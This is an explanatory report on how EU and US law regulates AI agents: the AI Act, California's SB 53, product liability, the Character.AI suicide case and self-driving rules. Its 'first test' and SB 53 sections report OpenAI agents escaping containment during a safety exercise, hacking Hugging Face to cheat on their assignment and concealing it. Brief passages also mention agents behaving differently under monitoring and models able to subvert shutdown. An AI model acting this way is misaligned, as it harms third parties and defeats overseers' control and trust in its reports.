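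Providers of these models can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), providers that follow the Code must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also test the model with tools attached, as part of an agent that takes a series of actions, and restrict or withhold the model if the risk is unacceptable.

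The Code also requires providers to assign four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). This makes it harder for a company to hold a safety duty collectively without anyone in particular being responsible for it.

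### One agent, two jobs

Suppose a start-up sells Errand, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. It runs on a larger company's model, which is over the 10^25 threshold. Errand is an agent in the technical sense, but the Act has no category for agents. The Commission holds that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are enough to cover agents.

Errand's first customer, a man who wants groceries, has no duties because he is a private user. The start-up, as the provider of an AI system, must make sure that people who deal with Errand, such as a shop's customer service staff, know it is AI. It must also avoid the banned practices, so Errand must not manipulate the customer in ways likely to cause significant harm. The larger company has its usual duties for the model. Buying groceries is not on the high-risk list, so the longest set of duties does not apply.

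That conclusion depends on how the start-up advertises Errand. Under the European Commission's draft, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude the listed uses. If the start-up did this, Errand would be high-risk even when buying eggs. The start-up would have to design it so that a person could oversee and stop it, and the design might well include a confirmation step like the one that failed in Fowler's case.

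Classification also depends on what people are shopping for. In its examples, the European Commission counts a platform as high-risk if it uses AI to rank self-employed service providers for consumers, because the ranking affects the providers' livelihoods. A platform would therefore be covered if it used Errand to rank plumbers, but not if it used Errand to rank brands of eggs.

Errand's second customer is an employer with 400 job applications, who asks it to pick the best five. This is a listed use. The Commission's examples include a tool that produces a "top 5 candidates" list for recruiters, which counts as high-risk even though the recruiters can ignore the list. Adding a human reviewer does not change the category, because high-risk systems need human oversight to comply.

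Someone now has to manage Errand's risks, document how it works, check its accuracy and keep records. Who this is depends on what the start-up told its customers:

| How the start-up presents Errand | Provider of the hiring system | What the start-up owes |
|---|---|---|
| As an assistant for anything, with no consistent exclusions | The start-up | All the provider's duties |
| As a shopping assistant, without mentioning high-risk uses | The employer | Technical documents, known failures and access for testing |
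| As a shopping assistant that customers must not adapt for high-risk uses | The employer | No duty to help |

In the first case, the employer is a deployer. It has to follow the start-up's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep logs and tell applicants that it is using the system. In the other two cases, the employer becomes the provider because it changed Errand's purpose.

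The third case is the worst for safety. The employer must document and test an agent it did not build, and the company that built it can refuse to help. The start-up has good reason to prefer this arrangement, since it only has to exclude high-risk uses clearly and consistently. A line in the terms of service is not enough if its advertisements show Errand sorting CVs. But the draft is not binding, and the Commission is still preparing separate guidelines on when a customer becomes a provider.

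Errand did not change between the two jobs. An older shopping program could not have judged job applicants, so the employer would have had to buy or commission a new program, and somebody would probably have checked the law first. AAIF's industry guide *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* recommends reviewing an agent's classification whenever a team changes its purpose, tools, access to data or the people it affects. But an office assistant can change Errand's purpose by typing a sentence, without knowing that the change calls for a review.

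The employer has none of these high-risk duties yet, because they start in December 2027. Even then, the Act generally exempts systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, until their design changes significantly. AI companies update their agents often, so a product like Errand may not stay exempt for long.

### Does the Act cover agents well enough?

Few people dispute that the Act applies to agents. The Commission said so in an FAQ, according to the law firm ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (May 2026). (In the title, "AI brokers" seems to mean "AI agents", and "RIA" seems to be the Act's Spanish abbreviation.) People disagree about whether rules written for other kinds of software make agents safe.

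The case in favour is that agents do harm in particular settings, and the Act already regulates the most sensitive of those settings. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) stresses that an agent's high-risk status depends on where people use it, not on its architecture. An applicant unfairly rejected by Errand is no better off than one unfairly rejected by a simple scoring program, so it makes sense to protect both equally. A separate category for agents would also give companies a reason to argue that their products were not agents.

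Gardhouse and colleagues raise the strongest objection. They argue that the Act rests on three assumptions: that a system has clear limits when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each company's role is distinct. All three are doubtful for an agent like Errand, because it can take on new tasks and use new tools, and its behaviour depends on a model that the start-up did not train.

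They also question what "accurate" means for an agent. A bank can compare a credit-scoring model's predictions with whether borrowers repaid. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and there may be no single correct decision to compare its choices with.

Another of their examples is a vending machine run by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. A later version at The Wall Street Journal's offices lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A buyer would not learn about such uneven failures from an average accuracy score. Running a vending machine is also not a listed use, so the accuracy requirement would not necessarily apply.

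Hacker and Holweg raise a further criticism about systems made of several agents. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, they want regulators to shift their attention to the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. The Commission's draft partly deals with this by treating linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A company therefore can't avoid the high-risk category by having one agent read CVs, another score candidates and a third draw up the final list. However, this rule doesn't settle how to test the ways the agents might interact.

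The draft guidelines address the objection about unclear purposes better than the other objections. They make the provider of a broadly advertised agent responsible unless the provider takes real steps to limit the agent's use. They do not explain how to measure the accuracy of an agent with an open-ended task, or how a person can usefully oversee software bought to work without supervision. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum was still discussing whether to make agents one of its topics.

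### The first test

An incident in the summer of 2026 tested how the Act works for agents. During a safety exercise, over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The high-risk list did not cover the agents, because nobody had intended them for a listed use. The rules on models with systemic risk were more useful, since they cover loss of control and cyberattacks regardless of an agent's intended use. Days after the attack, the Commission gained the power to enforce those rules. It has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies have changed in response. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first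 enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the affair the first test of the Act's enforcement.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has called the Act a strong basis for dealing with AI agents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Her claim is stronger on legal powers than on staff. When the powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

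### Laws that start with the developer

American states have taken a narrower approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", whatever the models are for. It defines these as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's, so the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation would exceed the EU's but not California's.

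The main duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that it will also apply to frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue, but will give them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, no other state required this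 when Illinois adopted it. An audit partly addresses the open letter's complaint about self-declarations, though much will depend on what the auditors can see.

The start-up and the employer would have no duties under any of these laws, since neither trained a frontier model. The larger company's duties would be the same whether Errand bought eggs or rejected applicants. An applicant in Chicago who suspected discrimination would have to rely on a different law.

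SB 53 addresses what models do only after it has set out which companies it covers. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. It also includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. In each case the harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law therefore treats the model as an agent in the technical sense but places the legal duties on the developer.

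SB 53 requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The duty does not cover deception during a test designed to provoke it. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents hid their cheating during a safety exercise, so whether the duty applied could depend on whether the exercise was designed to provoke deception.

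### A ban based on what AI can do

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would classify AI systems by their abilities. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. A system would also count if it were capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban developing or deploying such systems and halt work on advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set its rules. It has not become law.

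The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, which its sponsors regard as steps towards superintelligence. The news site Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit programs that can subvert shutdown commands. This kind of rule targets the danger more directly than a compute threshold does, because it would ban even a small model that could resist shutdown while allowing a huge one that only forecast the weather.

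Deciding which systems have the trait is difficult. An agent that can edit files on the computer it runs on might be able to block its own shutdown, even if it never tries. If the ability alone is enough, the ban could cover many ordinary programming agents. If the agent must also be inclined to use that ability, regulators need a test for the inclination. Gardhouse and colleagues point to evidence that agents can behave differently when they expect monitoring, which could make such a test unreliable.

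The first part of the definition has a similar problem, since today's best models already match people on many cognitive tasks. The magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. If the bill is meant to stop only future systems, it needs to distinguish them more clearly from current ones, though supporters of a pause might not mind it covering both. Reason also reported that Casar had called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

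### What each approach misses

These laws sort AI in four ways, and most of them use more than one:

| Sort by | Example | Do the duties change when Errand moves from shopping to hiring? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The EU's high-risk list | Yes | Harm in unlisted uses, and changes of use that nobody notices |
| Scale | The EU's 10^25 presumption | No | Capable models that were cheap to train, and abilities that come from added tools |
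| Developer | SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | No | Small companies, and those that only build on or use a model |
| Behaviour | The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Only if hiring reveals a banned trait | Everyday harm from systems without the trait, and traits that tests fail to find |

The EU's high-risk list partly supports the earlier claim that things which fit no category escape duties. The Act's high-risk duties don't apply to the AI vending machine, but general consumer law still applies to what it sells.

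Scale and revenue are the easiest criteria to check. Before training a model, a company knows roughly how much computing power it will use, and its accounts show its revenue. But a computing threshold can become outdated as engineers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Under a revenue threshold, a small company could download a powerful open model, remove its safeguards and avoid the main duties in SB 53 because it earns too little.

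A system's behaviour is closest to what people fear, but it is the hardest criterion to establish in advance. If a law banned systems for their behaviour, a faulty test could outlaw a harmless product or let a dangerous one through. SB 53 uses behaviour where mistakes do less harm. Computing power and revenue decide which companies have the main duties, and a model's behaviour helps decide what they must report. A developer that mistook a harmless malfunction for deception would file an unnecessary report, but it could keep its product on the market.

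## Who pays for harm when AI counts as a product?

A regulator can fine Errand's maker for breaking the AI Act, but the money does not go to the people Errand has harmed. To get compensation, they usually have to sue. What they must prove depends on whether the court treats Errand as a product, a service or speech.

Suppose a customer tells Errand that she has a peanut allergy and asks it to order a birthday cake. Errand orders one with peanuts, and she ends up in hospital. If she sues for *negligence*, she has to show that the start-up failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. The start-up can answer that it tested Errand as thoroughly as any sensible company would. Under *strict product liability*, she has to show that Errand was defective and that the defect hurt her, and the start-up can't defend itself by showing that it was careful.

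| How the court treats the AI | What the victim usually has to prove | Typical defence |
|---|---|---|
| Product | A defect caused the harm | The product was as safe as people could expect, or nobody could have discovered the defect |
| Service | The company was careless, and this caused the harm | The company took reasonable care |
| Speech | As for a service or product, and also that free-speech law allows the claim | The constitution protects the words |

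The first two rows differ less in practice than in theory. When a victim sues over a product's design, many American courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which is close to asking whether the maker was careful.

American courts have traditionally hesitated to call software a product, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. EU legislation now treats software as a product.

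### Europe's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026 (*Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2026). Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or the company's servers, and an AI provider counts as a manufacturer. Open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

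Errand is therefore a product. If the mistake came from a defect in the larger company's model, the customer could claim the full amount from either company, and neither could use its terms of service to limit what it owes her.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, including some careless ones. A notice that Errand "can make mistakes" would not by itself make it safe. But if the customer had ignored a large peanut warning on the box, the court could reduce her compensation.

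Under the new rules, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but not if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. If Errand took account of allergies in January but stopped after an update in March, the start-up would still be liable. According to the EU Directive's preamble, a manufacturer should also remain liable when it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, so arguing that it never programmed the behaviour would be a poor defence.

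An update or an AI system's continued learning can change a product so much that the law treats it as a new one, which could gradually bring older AI products under the new rules.

The start-up would have one more defence, the *development risk defence*. It would have to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, not just that it was unaware of the defect itself. Since developers already know that language models sometimes ignore instructions, this defence would probably work better for a new kind of failure than for the cake.

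### Proving what went wrong

The customer still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. She can't inspect the model, and she may not have a full record of what Errand did. The Directive helps her in several ways.

If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the start-up to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the start-up refuses, the court must presume that Errand was defective. The court must also presume a defect if she shows an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding in normal use. Ordering peanuts against a clear instruction might count as an obvious malfunction.

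If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it likely caused her injury. She does not have to explain how the model works. The start-up can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The AI Act's categories also affect liability, because a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If Errand were a high-risk system and lacked the logs the Act requires, a victim could use that to support her claim. The logging duty would not apply to an ordinary shopping assistant, so she would need to support her claim another way. So a company that keeps its product out of the high-risk category may also make it harder for victims to sue.

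### Where national laws stand

EU countries must write the Directive into their own laws by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

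If a country misses the deadline, victims may have to rely on its old rules for a while, because a directive does not normally bind private companies until a national law implements it.

The countries are also supposed to adopt nearly identical rules, but Reed Smith found differences. Finland will continue to deny companies the development risk defence, as the Directive allows. Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold for the presumption in technically complex cases, which the Directive does not expressly allow. Courts may have to decide whether the two countries can keep it.

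### What the Directive leaves out

The new rules cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. They do not cover purely financial loss, so Fowler could not use them to recover his $31.43, even if he lived in Paris. They do not cover discrimination by itself either, so a job applicant whom Errand unfairly rejected would need a different law.

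Businesses can't claim, which rules out a company like Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into during a safety exercise. A private person harmed in such a test might also struggle to claim, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it had not put the product on the market or into service.

A second directive, on AI liability, could have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make negligence claims about AI easier, partly by letting courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Victims whom the product rules don't cover must rely on contract law and ordinary national negligence rules, usually without the new help with evidence.

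The attack on Hugging Face revived the argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, says that several members of the European Parliament see gaps in the law when companies run harmful experiments. Parliament debated the issue on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which she said nobody calls innovative, and wanted a liability act that would cover testing and development.

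Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. Her reply addresses concerns about missing safety duties better than concerns about compensation, because the Act lets regulators fine companies but gives victims no right to damages.

### A chatbot on trial in Florida

The best-known American case began with the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida. The *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida sets out his mother Megan Garcia's allegations, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage. In April 2023, Sewell began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. He spoke mostly to ones based on *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one and could not go a day without it. He became withdrawn and left his basketball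 team. A therapist who did not know about the app attributed his problems to social media.

In February 2024, his parents took away his phone. He found it several days later and told the character he could come home to her right away. The chatbot encouraged him to come home, and he took his own life moments later.

Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. The founders had developed an earlier chatbot model at Google, but Google refused to release it, citing its safety policies. They left to start the company, and Google rehired them in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

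The defendants argued that the app was a service and its output was protected speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her holding that the app was a product for claims arising from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of alleged design defects, including a lack of age checks and reporting tools.

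*New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes two earlier cases that Conway used for this distinction. One court had refused to treat the video game *Mortal Kombat* as a product when a mother blamed its content for her son's stabbing. Another had treated the Lyft app as a product when someone hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app's design.

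Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared the output to video games but, in her view, had not explained the similarity. She let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. She also allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component maker to proceed, because Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google.

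Conway added in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" and so has no constitutional rights of its own. Another footnote takes its definition of AI from the 2020 federal law, which uses the older phrase "human-defined objectives", but neither footnote determined who might have to pay.

The ruling let the case continue but did not establish that the app was defective. The court refused to allow an early appeal, and Rinkerman reports that the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on largely undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence, and no higher court reviewed the ruling. Other courts do not have to follow it, though lawyers now cite it widely.

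### After Garcia

In 2025, plaintiffs filed seven lawsuits in California alleging that OpenAI had caused or contributed to users' suicides. A case from May 2026, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, concerns harm to someone other than the user. Vandana Joshi sued over the death of Tiru Chabba in a shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, including by telling him when the campus would be busiest. She argues that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to alert a human to such conversations.

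In her lawsuit, Joshi calls ChatGPT a product and points out that OpenAI does too. She also accuses OpenAI of *negligent entrustment*, which normally means giving a dangerous object to someone unfit to use it. But she says the conversations amounted to conspiracy, which sounds more like something an agent would do than an object. Whichever way she describes ChatGPT, her allegations are against OpenAI, which may invoke a federal law that protects online services from liability as publishers of other people's content.

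The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would classify every AI system as a product. Its opening findings describe AI as shifting decisions from humans to software, but like SB 53, the bill would hold people and companies responsible.

A victim could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The last would be a strict liability claim. A product's "design" would include its unexpected skills and behaviours. Companies that use a system would be liable if they substantially modified or intentionally misused it. They would sometimes also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

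Unlike the EU's Directive, the bill covers financial harm, which would have helped Fowler. It also bans contract terms that waive a victim's rights. Someone suing over careless design would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, but the bill, oddly, does not clearly require this for strict liability. Courts would have to work out whether the omission was deliberate.

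The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, says this could be unfair to defendants. In mid-2026 the bill was still with the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

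### Should AI count as a product?

Wagman's test of who can prevent harm most cheaply also supplies the main argument for product status, since the answer is usually the developer. Suppose an agent that tidies computers has a million users, and each year it wrongly deletes the photos of one user in 10,000. If recovering them costs €500 each time, the yearly loss is:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × €500 = €50,000

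A backup step that costs €20,000 a year would prevent four-fifths of these losses, saving €40,000. Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the losses, so it will want to add the step. Under negligence, the developer pays only if a user can show that a reasonable company would have added the step, so it might skip the step to save €20,000 and hope nobody finds out. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for safety measures that a court would never have considered.

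The calculation assumes that victims sue. Few people would go to court over a loss of €500 or less. Treating AI as a product is therefore likely to do more to prevent deaths and serious injuries than to prevent small everyday losses, unless many victims can sue together.

The law professor Eric Goldman makes the fullest case against treating AI as a product. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that product liability is for physical goods and that online services are never products. He thinks Conway's distinction between an app's design and its expression is illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. For example, Garcia's side treated a chatbot's insistence that it is a real person as a dangerous feature, while Goldman sees it as editorial content.

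Goldman also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the government could not constitutionally require them. The Supreme Court weakened that argument about a month after Conway's ruling, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, though it did not rule on chatbots.

The free-speech group FIRE criticized the ruling on different grounds, arguing in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that putting words together to convey a message is the essence of speech, whatever technology produces them. If courts could punish developers for harmful ideas in a chatbot's replies, developers might remove lawful ideas that somebody dislikes.

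Another difficulty is that chatbots have no fixed job. An engineer can test whether a toaster overheats, but a chatbot can produce almost any sentence. A change that prevents one harmful reply may block many useful ones. For example, a chatbot that refused every conversation about suicide could fail someone looking for help. Users also influence the output. On Character.AI, they can write their own characters, although Garcia alleged that these characters still relied mainly on the company's programming and training.

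These objections are strongest when the complaint is about what a chatbot wrote, and much weaker when it is about a missing safeguard, such as a way to alert a human in an emergency. They hardly apply to the peanut cake, because ordering a cake for someone is not expressing an idea. As companies build more AI that acts instead of only talking, the speech defence should cover a smaller share of the harm.

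Europe has the same problem. Under the Directive, software is a product but information is not. If Errand buys poisonous mushrooms, the claim is fairly simple. If a chatbot wrongly tells a forager that a mushroom is edible, the developer can argue that the harm came from information, the forager will argue that the software malfunctioned, and judges will have to decide which description fits.

Goldman also worries that if model suppliers are liable for whatever others build, they may stop letting outside developers use their models, which would leave the market to a few large firms. The risk is real, but exempting suppliers would leave the start-up to pay for defects in a model that it can't inspect or repair.

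### Has the threat of lawsuits made AI safer?

In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, Durbin says his bill would force companies to develop products "with safety in mind". There is little evidence yet on whether liability has this effect on AI developers.

The most suggestive example is Character.AI, which announced suicide prevention resources on the day Garcia sued, according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. In November 2025, while the case was pending, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The lawsuit may well have contributed to both changes. But the company could have prepared the resources before it knew about the suit, and by late 2025 it was also under pressure from regulators, legislators and the press. It is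 also unclear whether either change depended on classifying the AI as a product, since Garcia had also sued for negligence.

Settlements make the effect harder to study. If outsiders don't know what Character Technologies paid or promised, other developers can't easily tell how much a similar failure would cost them.

The EU's new rules could eventually provide better evidence. Researchers could compare the safeguards on the same AI product inside and outside the EU, before and after December 2026, though they would find no difference if the company improved its product everywhere. Insurance premiums might provide more evidence, because insurers have to price the risk and may charge less for products with better safeguards. The European Commission's first evaluation of the Directive is due by 9 December 2030 and must cover the Directive's costs, its benefits and the availability of insurance.

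## What happens when software does a job the law wrote for a person?

Product liability depends on what a company sold. Rules in traffic and medical law also depend on who did a particular job, and legislators wrote them assuming that drivers and doctors would be human. When software takes over the job, regulators have two options, both of which car regulators have tried. They can keep treating a nearby human as the one doing the job, or they can treat the software as doing it and decide which company is responsible for it.

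### Who is driving?

Regulators and carmakers commonly describe automated driving with six levels from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE, an association of engineers, first published the document, known as J3016, in 2014. Each level specifies who or what does each part of the driving.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when something fails | Where it works |
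|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, human does the other | Human | Human | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Human | Human | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Human | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a human could drive |

Whether a car is Level 2 or Level 3 determines who the driver is. A Level 2 car may steer, brake and change lanes, but the human has to watch the road throughout and remains the driver. At Level 3 the system does all the driving while it is on, and the human only has to be ready to take over. At Level 4 anyone in the car is a passenger.

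These roles depend on the car's design, not on what people do in it. A driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, and a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when a human tester sits behind the wheel. According to SAE International, no set of tests can establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do.

SAE International's levels of driving automation work well enough as a common vocabulary for engineers, and SAE describes them as technical rather than legal. But regulators have since written them into rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, uses SAE's definition of "Level 2" in its crash-reporting order. Because manufacturers assign the levels to their own systems, the level they choose partly determines what they have to report.

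### A driver without feet

In November 2015, Google asked NHTSA how federal safety standards applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The standards defined the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control, and nobody in Google's car would fit that definition.

NHTSA (2016) agreed to treat Google's self-driving system as the driver. It reasoned that if no occupant could drive the car, the driver was "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

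This was of limited help to Google. The brake standard required a foot control. NHTSA pointed out that the software had no feet, and the agency could not use interpretation to avoid such plain wording. Another standard required certain controls to be operable by the driver and certain warning lights to be visible to the driver. NHTSA accepted that the software could be this driver too, but it had no way to test whether a light was "visible to" a computer, so it could not conclude that the car complied. Google would have to apply for exemptions or wait for new rules.

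The letter did not transfer any duty to the software either. It described the system as an item of motor vehicle equipment, and federal law requires the manufacturer to certify that its vehicles meet the standards. The software was thus both an agent in the technical sense and a car part that Google was responsible for. The letter covered only how vehicle standards applied to Google's design, so it did not settle who would get a speeding ticket.

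### What companies must report after a crash

Reporting duties differ between the two classes of system. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, applies to crashes on public roads if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash.

| What happened | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an inflated air bag, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
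| None of these, but a vehicle needed towing | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |

The duty to report falls on manufacturers and operators, not private owners. A company that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

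NHTSA kept these thresholds in May 2026. It justified the extra reports by saying that an automated driving system does the whole driving task without a driver's involvement. The agency expects about 5,425 crash reports a year for Levels 3 to 5, of which 2,615, nearly half, would be monthly reports on minor crashes (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). Nobody would have to file those 2,615 reports if the same cars were labeled Level 2.

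Raw counts therefore can't show which kind of system is safer. NHTSA also doesn't collect total mileage under the order, and it says it did not design the programme for such comparisons.

NHTSA found that under earlier versions of the order, some companies had reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, while others had made the opposite mistake. Errors in both directions suggest confusion more than evasion. The current order closes one obvious loophole by counting a prototype as an automated driving system if the company intends it to become one, even with a safety driver on board.

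### Tesla in California

The hardest case is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can change lanes and make turns but requires a human to monitor the road. Tesla classifies it as Level 2. Under California's vehicle code, a car with driver assistance is not an autonomous vehicle if the technology can't drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator".

Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022) reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was reconsidering whether its autonomous-vehicle rules should cover the system Tesla was testing. If they did, Tesla would have to disclose every crash on public roads, even when a human was steering.

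Tesla still had the lighter duties in 2026, when it also ran a ride-hailing service in California with human drivers. According to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026), a state official confirmed that the service fell outside the reporting programme for autonomous vehicles. Tesla's competitors Waymo and Zoox must report the location of each trip, the miles driven and any time a car is stuck for more than two minutes or needs remote help.

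Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing, to extend quarterly reporting to Level 2 services. Waymo had an obvious commercial interest in the change. Tesla (2025) objected that it would "conflate distinct technologies", produce data of little value and discourage companies from using a system that prevents crashes. Tesla added that the commission could consult the federal crash reports instead. But for Level 2, those reports omit the minor crashes and stoppages that the state programme is meant to reveal.

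Waymo also wanted to stop Level 2 services from calling themselves "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Tesla (2026) called this unnecessary because California already bans misleading advertising. The state had just applied that ban to Tesla. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (California DMV, 2025) announces a decision that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. Tesla had advertised a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", although its cars could not operate autonomously.

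Tesla was right that a remedy existed, but it took more than four years, from the start of the advertisements in May 2021 to the decision in December 2025. An administrative law judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the dealer suspension by addressing its use of the name "Autopilot".

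There is a good case for keeping the Level 2 label. If the software needs supervision, calling it autonomous would be false and might persuade people to stop paying attention. A human driver can also be useful. When a power cut hit San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross darkened junctions. The staff could not keep up, and cars stopped in traffic. Tesla says its cars, with drivers on board, completed every ride that day.

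The label is weak because it depends on attention that people may not give. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) notes that these owners remain legally in control. Someone whose car has driven them to work without trouble for a year will find it hard to watch the road as closely as they did on the first day.

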